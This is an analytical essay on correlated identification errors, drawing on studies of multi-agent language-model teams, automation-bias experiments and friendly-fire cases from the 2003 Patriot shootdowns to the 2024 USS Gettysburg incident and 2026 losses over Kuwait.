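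*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of AI agents in 260 configurations. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft and software repair. Each arrangement had the same tools and a similar computing budget.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
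| Independent agents, results joined without checking | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator that checks their work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, from records of the agents' steps, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Independent agents failed on 63.0 percent of tasks and the single agent on 53.4 percent, so independent agents failed 1.18 times as often, not 17 times. The researchers put the ratio of failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they allowed for other differences between the arrangements, the extra-work factor did not significantly predict performance.

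In 16 to 25 percent of cases, single agents left out facts they had already established. With a coordinator, the rate fell to 8 percent, while among independent agents it stayed at 24 percent. A military summary might similarly omit the age of a report or an analyst's doubt about a label. When agents with a coordinator could also contact each other directly, misunderstood messages and similar coordination failures occurred in 12 percent of cases.

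The best arrangement also depended on the task. A team with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, because separate agents could study separate sources at the same time. Every team did worse than a single agent at planning, where each step depended on the one before. Summarising an operational picture seems closer to the financial task. But in the main comparison, each team's agents came from the same model family, so a coordinator might notice a missing fact or a contradiction and still accept a mistake it would have made itself.

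Repetition makes agents more likely to adopt an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many others took it up. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced step by step. In the paper's model, an agent's chance of adopting the error rises with the number of neighbours that already hold it:

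chance of adoption = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Each p is the chance that the agent adopts the error from one neighbour. If every p is 0.2, the agent has a 20 percent chance of adopting the error with one neighbour, 49 percent with three and 89 percent with ten. The effect resembles double counting in track fusion.

More capable models may not solve this. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that larger models give more persuasive reasons, which makes the next agent more likely to defer. That is plausible, but deferring to a better model is often correct, and a small model's independent objection can still be wrong.

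### What carries over to military systems

These results come from exam questions, street scenes and office tasks, so the mechanism is more likely than the exact figures to apply to military systems. Copies of a model will repeat its mistakes in any field, and a contract with a second supplier is weak evidence that the second supplier's model fails on different cases from the first.

Military systems could make the same errors more or less often than the models in civilian tests. Shared errors could be more common because few pictures exist of rare foreign equipment, so developers may rely on the same ones, and because opponents look for inputs that deceive as many systems as possible. Shared errors could be less common because a radar and a camera respond to different properties of a vehicle, whereas the language models in these tests all read the same text. Fielded air-defence systems also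 still use written rules for much of their identification, and errors from those rules have different causes than errors from AI models.

Armed forces rarely publish their test data, and an accuracy figure for each model would not be enough to calculate error agreement, which requires both models' answers to the same cases. The test also has to be large. Two models that are each 99 percent accurate, with an error correlation of 0.1, are both wrong on about one image in 1,000, so a test of 1,000 images has about a one-in-three chance of showing no joint errors.

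## Crews who trust the classification: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Shared software led to mistaken attacks long before armed forces used learned models. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system classified two friendly aircraft as missiles, and its crews shot them down, killing three people. In a third incident, an American fighter fired at a Patriot radar. Patriot's computer classified objects by written rules about features such as speed and flight path, and batteries in several countries used the same kind of rules.

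Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a computer had few other objects to confuse with a warhead. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles that flew too fast for people to handle each step. By 2003 Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and automatic operation was normal.

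### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 22 March, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force Tornados was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a symbol on a Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Such missiles home in on a radar's emissions. The crew sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

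The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. One was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide. A descending Tornado that gave no IFF reply fitted this definition. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

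Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The air force had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 challenge, but nobody had loaded its codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

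The crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may refer to different parts of the engagement, but either way the crew had little time to make enquiries by radio. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise missiles in general rather than the ones Iraq had. They had little training in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

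The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board judged that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

US Central Command's own investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command's news release attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. But the transponder failure doesn't fully explain the error, because with narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile, the Tornado would only have been classified as unknown.

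### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. This was supposed to give crews a chance to check a target again before firing.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to their carrier. A Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also classified the jet's track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. This account comes from a Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the summary, the matching reports made operators at both batteries and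 the centre "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The false track therefore appeared at more than one battery, and each report made the others more believable. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, gives more detail in *Blue On Blue*. His unnamed Army sources said that the forward battery's display showed a missile that several batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. It looked more credible than any false track the crew had seen. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so it may be impossible to establish how far software or people had matched the tracks.

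Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, had earlier proposed a specific mechanism. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* describes a case in which two similar radars track the same aircraft. A radar calculates range from the time its pulse takes to return, and each extra microsecond adds 150 metres. If the second radar's pulse bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar 0.1 milliseconds after that radar's own echo, the first radar will show another object about 15 km beyond the aircraft. At certain heights and distances, this false object's speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

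Postol's mechanism is only a hypothesis, as he acknowledges in his title. If he is right, a second radar could cause a false track instead of checking it. Each radar would see its phantom along its own line of sight, so two phantoms from one aircraft would usually be in different places. A careful comparison of positions might then have exposed them, but a message that another battery was also tracking a missile would have made them more credible.

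Accounts of the launch differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer in charge there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Riggs' sources describe the same sequence. On Hawley's account, there was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, so its seeker searched the area and found the F/A-18. Because of the precaution introduced after the Tornado shootdown, an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

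The other F/A-18 survived. According to Riggs, a battery about 100 miles further south also saw its classification change from unknown object to ballistic missile and received orders to launch. That battery was further back and had more time, so its officers held fire while they examined the flight data.

### The F-16

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar had locked on to it, according to Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The attack hurt nobody. The F-16 used an AGM-88, an anti-radiation missile. Another Patriot crew had mistaken the Tornado for that kind of missile two days before.

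Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the crew had left the battery on automatic so that they could take cover, and that the radar had wrongly identified the jet as hostile. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. The battery's error helped cause the pilot's, because a pilot would expect an enemy about to fire to lock its radar on him. The pilot would probably not have attacked if either side had identified the other correctly.

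In both the Tornado and F-16 incidents, a Patriot battery had classified a friendly aircraft as a threat and had no outside information to correct it. Central Command called the incidents "separate and distinct", according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, but that is true only of the immediate events.

### A rare fault and 41,000 flights

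The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, studied Patriot's record in the war and published a summary of its classified report. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while some 60 Patriot fire units were operating. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (U.S. Army, 2004) gives the number as 54 batteries. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

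If each of the 60 units had seen all 41,000 flights, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. No radar covered the whole theatre, so each unit saw only some of the flights. But a radar observes each aircraft many times, and the board put the possible observations in the millions. With 2.5 million independent chances and an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of errors is 2.5, and the probability of at least one is about 92 percent. At the same error rate, a trial with 10,000 chances would have a 99 percent probability of showing no errors.

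That calculation assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic because a fault in a classification rule recurs whenever an aircraft meets the same conditions, such as a steep descent with a dead transponder, whichever battery is tracking it. Misclassification was also more common than one in a million. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already revealed the problem, but the developers did not fully fix it and the crews' training did not cover it. Riggs refers to hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment. False tracks that also got past IFF, the crew and the command centre were rare.

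Suppose there were 300 false missile tracks and nine real missiles. If crews fired on all nine missiles and correctly rejected 99 percent of the false tracks, they would still have fired on three false tracks. Three of their twelve engagements, or 25 percent, would have been mistakes. The actual share was similar. The Army counted eleven engagements by US units, of which two, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. That count seems to leave out at least one launch. According to battle logs quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a battery automatically fired at a false track about twelve hours before the Tornado was lost, and the crew could not override it in time.

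The same two mistakes can be counted per flight (two in 41,000) or per engagement (two in eleven). The rate per flight makes Patriot look very safe for an individual pilot, but the rate per engagement is more useful to a crew who must decide whether a missile symbol is real, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

### The same error without a network

The battery's own radar and computer misclassified the Tornado. The error didn't come from other units, with which the crew had almost no contact. Another isolated battery in the same place, with the same criteria and the same missing codes, would very likely have made the same error. In the terms used for backup equipment, the coupling factor was the shared design and training.

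False tracks also appeared in units far apart. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs says that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. Riggs witnessed a case in Kuwait, where an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into a battalion's operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to the Army report, units in Kuwait never heard about the problem in Jordan, and could have reduced its effects if they had.

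The two shootdowns had different technical causes. The Tornado was a real object that met overly broad criteria, while the crew that shot down the F/A-18 apparently fired at a track that had no missile behind it. The closer connection between them was how the Army had taught crews to respond. Hawley quotes the Army's inquiry, which criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Soldiers learned the same routines wherever they served, so cutting the data links between batteries would not have removed this source of correlated errors.

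### The case for more links

Both the British board and the Defense Science Board wanted batteries to know more about what others could see. The British board listed the battery's autonomous operation as a factor in the Tornado's loss. The Defense Science Board named poor situational awareness as one of the main shortfalls across the whole air-defence system, which included Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft. It found that people tended to assume these systems routinely exchanged and matched their tracks, but that the links, the track-matching software and the overall design to do so were "simply not there". A battery could be "very much alone", and even its connection to its own battalion was sometimes weak.

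The Army's Center for Lessons Learned had reached much the same view within months of the war. In a briefing described by Government Executive, it wrote that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units" and complained that not everyone on the battlefield had continuous access to the air picture.

A shared picture could have helped the Tornado by giving the battery's crew its track history. An anti-radiation missile's track would have begun at launch, perhaps a minute or two earlier. A radar aircraft that had followed the Tornado out of Iraq would have had a much longer track, and would also have seen it flying home with another coalition aircraft. The crew could have ruled out a missile on this evidence without any IFF reply. The available records don't show that another unit had such a track and could have sent it in time, but the board, which had access to the flight recorder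 and to British and American witnesses, thought a wider picture would probably have helped.

The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to reconcile with a simple call for more sharing, because exchanging reports between Patriot batteries strengthened a false belief. Those batteries had the same type of radar and the same classification rules. An AWACS aircraft would have viewed the jet from above with a different radar and could have sent its own IFF challenge. Links to a different kind of sensor could therefore have corrected the error.

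Connecting different systems is also technically difficult. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that the underlying problem was how to fuse data from many different sensors. He had reported in 1995 that the military services used different message formats, terms and algorithms for matching tracks.

The Army later gave battalion command centres satellite radios for voice and data, and improved the software that identified and matched tracks. Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, including lost connections and badly matched tracks. He wrote in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when crews faced something they had not trained for.

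After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each shot. They did not fire again during the war. Hawley points out that getting approval would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile, and that luckily no more arrived.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

The general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre was troubled by what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation", and asked Hawley's team to investigate. Hawley concluded that the crews had shown automation bias. He held the people who designed the system and trained the crews mostly responsible, because the operators had done what the Army taught them.

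The soldiers' trust was not absolute. Riggs heard them express doubts about the tracks, and on the day after the F/A-18 was lost, the same forward battery's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers did not believe the display and held fire. The previous day's track had seemed more believable partly because others had reported it too. Because the soldiers' trust depended on how convincing the evidence looked, false corroboration was especially dangerous.

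Experiments help separate automation bias from the confusion of battle. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries used an AI system's advice in an identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Patriot crews in 2003 arguably resembled the middle group, since they knew how to operate the system but had not learned where it failed. However, the participants were members of the public and were not in combat.

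*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to a decision to fire. Participants briefly saw images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then received a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. Participants still reversed their judgement in most cases where it disagreed, which made them considerably less accurate. Some deference was reasonable because the images were deliberately hard to judge, but the robot's opinion contained no information.

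Telling crews how reliable a system is may help them more than a general warning. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 people used a simulated combat identification aid. Like IFF, it could confirm a friendly soldier but returned "unknown" for everyone else. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the researchers told them how reliable it was. The experiment was small, but it is directly relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, because the Army had test results on misclassification and did not teach them to the crews.

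### Several people, one display

A Patriot control station had two operators side by side, and the battalion's command centre had its own staff, so in principle several people could catch a wrong classification. But if they all see only the same symbol, the second and third person have no new evidence, however alert they are.

Adding operators does not help catch errors that all of them would miss, just as adding backup pumps does not protect against a fault that disables every pump. If 80 percent of wrong symbols look so convincing that nobody questions them, forty operators at the same display will still miss at least 80 percent of the errors.

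In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues used a simulated flight task to test whether a second person helps. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but not less likely to miss events. A second person might help if given a separate task, such as checking the instruments without seeing the recommendation.

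Checking the same system again helps only if it holds data that can contradict the symbol. Riggs reports that the crew who fired on the F/A-18 could have pressed a key to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. The battery further south had time to check and held fire. If Postol's explanation is right, however, a phantom track could also have had a missile's speed, and checking the speed would have reinforced the mistake. In that case, a voice call to a radar aircraft would have been a better check, provided the person answering looked at the aircraft's own radar, not a track sent by Patriot.

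In a 2006 test, the Army tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in the control station to a larger Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley thought this could be a significant step, but said the Army would first have to show that the centre improved awareness of the situation and could act fast enough. The Aegis cruiser Vincennes had such a centre in 1988, and its crew shot down an airliner even though the centre's consoles showed the correct altitude.

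## Identification failures in the Red Sea and the Gulf, 2024 to 2026

Like Vincennes in 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on aircraft that posed no threat while people elsewhere in its force had better information. On 22 December 2024 it launched missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed.

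Two more cases followed in 2026, during the war with Iran. The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March and an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz in December. The Navy has published a 152-page investigation of the Gettysburg case, with many passages blacked out. Officials have issued only short statements on the other two cases, and most of the details come from anonymous sources.

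### The night of 21 December 2024

The Truman and its escorts were in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed Yemeni movement that was attacking ships there. The cruiser Gettysburg led the group's air defence. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It rejoined three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning that day's air strikes on Yemen.

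Press accounts differ on the time of the launches. Air Force Times puts them at 23:25 to 23:26 Zulu (Greenwich) time on 21 December, which was about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen. That fits Central Command's first statement, quoted by Janes, which placed the shootdown in the "early morning hours of 22 December". Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives 11:25 p.m. as local time, apparently by mistake. The times below are Zulu.

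The strike aircraft took off at about 17:00. Link 16 failed an hour later and stayed down until just after 21:00. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Navy expected, and the carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders sent some of the strike jets to help stop incoming drones and missiles. This surprised Captain Justin Hodges, Gettysburg's commander, who called his superiors to object. Because these jets were now flying missions outside the plan, the plan became a less reliable guide to where friendly aircraft were.

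The cruiser Gettysburg then cut back its main radar while its helicopter landed, as cruisers do to avoid harming the helicopter, and restored full coverage only shortly before it fired. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but it was having trouble with its own radar. Some radio calls from the returning jets went unanswered. People aboard the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two of the jets still in the air were labelled "unknown", and the crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

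At 23:25 the ship fired the first missile at a jet fitted out as a tanker, which had recently refuelled the second jet. The tanker's crew saw the launch and thought the ship was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. In the same minute the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols, or "blue tracks", on the supposed cruise missile. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

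The second missile followed within about a minute. The pilot of the second jet had seen the first explosion and lit the afterburners. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group's commander, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report.

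### Seven ways to recognise a friendly jet

The strike group had at least seven ways to identify the two jets as friendly, and on paper most of these methods used separate equipment.

| Source of identification | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Mode 5 IFF reply | The display at times showed old replies or none, or did not match replies to CEC tracks |
| The jet's own position report over Link 16 | The ship's position-report function was faulty, and the network had failed repeatedly |
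| Shared radar data through CEC | It did not match up with IFF, and one account has it switched off or broken that night |
| The cruiser's own radar | Reduced coverage while the helicopter landed |
| The E-2D's radar | Unspecified problems |
| The jet's radar emissions | An operator reportedly recognised them, but the report did not get through |
| Displays and voices outside the cruiser | They showed or said that the jet was friendly, but nobody stopped the second launch |

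The account of the emissions report comes from Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. He wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* months before the investigation came out, relying on people who knew parts of the story. Eyer says that Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports of radar emissions kept getting stuck in one program at the centre of the Aegis system. He also writes that CEC was down and that the ship had not reported this.

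If Eyer is right about the program, three of the seven sources had a common-mode failure in software. They used different antennas and measured different things, but their results passed through the same code before reaching users. The investigation, as quoted in the press, confirms that IFF and the Link 16 position reports were both faulty. Nothing in the quoted passages links both faults to one program, so that claim rests on Eyer and his informants.

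The radar problems came from a helicopter landing and a fault in an aircraft overhead, which were unrelated to the program on the cruiser and coincided with its failures partly by bad luck. But the gap in radar coverage may have done more harm than its length suggests. Eyer writes that at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. Afterwards the ship detected the jet again and marked it as an incoming missile. A continuous track would have kept the earlier identification, which a new track does not inherit.

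Eyer describes another safeguard, in which Aegis automatically sends the target a Mode 5 challenge before every launch and blocks the missile if it receives a valid reply. If a friendly jet's reply is lost inside the ship before reaching this interlock, the missile can still launch. Engineers could reverse the logic so that the ship cannot fire unless IFF is known to be working, but the ship would then be defenceless against real missiles whenever IFF failed. The change would not be worthwhile if IFF failed often. According to one account cited by Defense-Aerospace, the cruiser's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. If the breakdowns came at random, the chance of at least one in any given hour was about 37 percent.

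### What a blank display is worth

The investigation attributed the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Several sailors who stood watch at the ship's consoles later described frequent IFF trouble. But information about the failures was not passed properly up the chain of command, and those on duty during the shootdown did not know that IFF was faulty. Whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a classification that the computer had made, the cruiser's crew drew a conclusion from the absence of a friendly label.

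A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment works badly. The crew can't tell the difference, because a missing reply looks the same either way. Suppose that one in five unidentified objects heading for the carrier is a missile, that missiles never reply, and that working IFF shows no reply for 2 percent of friendly jets. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly jet, and it raises the probability of a missile from 20 to 93 percent. If the display loses half of all replies, 51 percent of friendly jets show none. A missing reply is then only about twice as likely for a missile, and it should raise the probability only to 33 percent.

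A missing Link 16 position report adds almost no evidence if one stuck program blocked both it and the first missing message, so the probability stays at about 33 percent. If the crew treat the second absence as independent and multiply by 50 again, they reach 99.8 percent. Double counting absences is harder to spot than double counting reports, because a message that never arrives carries no label showing where it was lost.

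These figures are only illustrative, and the crew's case was harder in one respect. Because people aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, they would have put the chance of a missile well above one in five before they looked at IFF. Eyer also mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its position reports were stuck inside the ship. The ship's consoles would have looked the same in either case.

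### The people who knew

The investigators found that the shootdown was preventable even though the crew's operational picture was wrong. In a passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they wrote that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The group lacked what the Navy calls forceful backup, which means speaking up repeatedly until a colleague corrects a mistake.

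Some people in the Truman group spoke up, but the jet was still shot down. Eyer writes that a woman aboard the carrier announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was a friend, but not often or loudly enough to get through. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. In 1988, by contrast, the captain of the frigate Sides correctly judged that Flight 655 was no threat but kept this to himself, and it was also shot down.

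The admiral of a Navy strike group works by what Eyer calls "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own authority unless the admiral overrules them. This saves time when missiles are coming in, but the admiral's staff can prevent a mistake only if someone intervenes. The investigation concluded that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. There was roughly a minute to do so after the first warning, which seems very little time for the staff to relay a legal officer's observation and the admiral to give an order. The finding that there was enough time is easier to accept for the hours before, when the group could have told the cruiser which jets were still flying and learned that its IFF was unreliable.

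The legal officer's display showed friendly symbols, so the correct identification was somewhere in the network but did not reach the people who were firing. More reliable sharing would probably have saved the jet. But sharing could also have hidden the error. The cruiser's mistaken label had evidently not replaced those symbols, and if the air-defence commander's label had automatically overwritten everyone else's, nobody would have seen a conflict.

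### A fault across the fleet

When the investigation was released, a senior surface-warfare officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability problem "was not just a cruiser issue. That was across the board." More than 30 US surface warships had fought in the region. The Navy had found several faults in Aegis software that put their crews at risk, and another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to fix them. The Navy has also started 15 training initiatives.

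The fault also existed on other ships, so it cannot by itself explain why Gettysburg fired. The radar gap, the changed plan and the crew's lack of practice with the group were specific to that ship and that night. But other crews had the same weakness without knowing it, and a second ship asked to confirm the target might have had the same blank display. The one advantage of a shared software fault is that the Navy can fix it on every ship once someone finds it.

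If the fault is an interoperability problem, testing the Mode 5 radios alone won't reveal it. A jet's transponder can answer correctly, and the ship's interrogator can receive the answer, while the combat system still fails to attach it to the right track. An operational test that could expose this fault has to follow a reply from the aircraft to the operator's screen, with CEC and Link 16 running, and check what the screen shows when one of them drops out. According to Eyer, the Navy's engineers had known since 2021 that reports of radar emissions could get stuck. He says ships receive their programs with known faults that nobody tells their crews about.

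The captain's share of the blame is disputed. The investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025). They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, but no equipment fault. Eyer had predicted that the Navy would blame one officer and leave wider problems unsolved.

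The full investigation is fairer to the captain than the summary. It says that some of the decisions that limited his options were beyond his control, and the fleet's commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the group's total risk. Still, the captain's case is weaker than Eyer suggests. The crew may not have known what was wrong with the ship's software, but its operators had seen IFF malfunction for weeks, which was reason enough to stop trusting a missing IFF response.

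### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States lost three F-15E Strike Eagles over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, while Kuwaiti forces were defending against an Iranian attack. (Some accounts say 1 March, perhaps by US time.) Al-Monitor's *Three US F-15s shot down in Kuwait 'friendly fire' incident* (2026) reports that Central Command called it "an apparent friendly-fire incident" during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All the crew members ejected.

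Other details are less certain. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* reports that, according to three people familiar with the first reports, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 launched three missiles and brought down all three jets. One of the Iranian drones had hit a base and killed six Americans. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites an unnamed US official for the three missiles and notes that Central Command would not comment during the investigation. It says the most important open question is why nobody identified the F-15Es as friendly. It is not public whether the Kuwaiti pilot sent any IFF challenges or whether the jets answered them.

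Video suggests that the fighter was close enough for its pilot to see the targets. Newdick, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, found this bizarre and thought a mistake with a longer-range weapon would be more believable. Visual identification usually doesn't depend on a network. If the reports are right, the pilot could have checked by sight, but either did not or the check did not prevent the mistake.

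In June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men, their faces hidden, who said they had flown two F-5 fighters to attack Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait. According to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), they claimed that their intrusion caused the confusion. Iran had an obvious interest in taking credit, but the claim is not absurd, because Central Command had itself mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft.

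Such an intrusion would reduce the evidence a pilot needs to judge a fighter hostile. If one in fifty of the fighters over Kuwait is Iranian, then to be 95 percent sure that a particular fighter is hostile, a pilot needs evidence about 930 times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. If a warning has convinced the pilot that half of the unidentified fighters are Iranian, a ratio of 19 is enough. These warnings usually go to everyone at once, so they reduce the evidence needed by every pilot and missile crew who hears them. Nobody has shown that this happened over Kuwait, but a true report can cause correlated errors in this way.

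The number of jets lost can also overstate the number of identification failures. If one pilot mistook a single formation for Iranian aircraft, all three losses came from one mistake.

### The claim that AI was to blame

Three days after the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked it to AI. The article calls the incident pivotal, particularly because it followed the dispute between the US defence secretary and Anthropic over fully automated weapons. That connects the two events only by timing. AI could have caused the shootdown only if a model chose the target, labelled it, or shaped the picture that the pilot relied on.

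The first possibility conflicts with reports that a pilot launched the missiles. There is no sign of the second, that a learned model in the fighter or on the ground marked the F-15Es as hostile. The third is the hardest to rule out, because US forces were using Maven widely during the war and a ground controller could have passed on a label or warning that a model had helped produce. But no official statement or anonymous account has described this, and a pilot at visual range needed such a label less than a missile crew at a console would.

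The claim is therefore unsupported, though an investigation could change that. It would need to show what led the pilot to believe the jets were Iranian and, if that identification came over a data link, which software and people produced it. For now, the ordinary explanations are more likely, because people have made the same mistake many times without AI.

### The F-16 near Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot ejected off the coast of Oman, and an uncrewed boat picked the pilot up. Central Command at first gave no cause. President Trump said the jet could have been hit or had a technical problem. According to Bickerton (2026), in *US F-16 crashes near Iran*, one Iranian news agency reported that Iran's air defences had shot the jet down, while the Iranian military suggested another American F-16 had shot it down.

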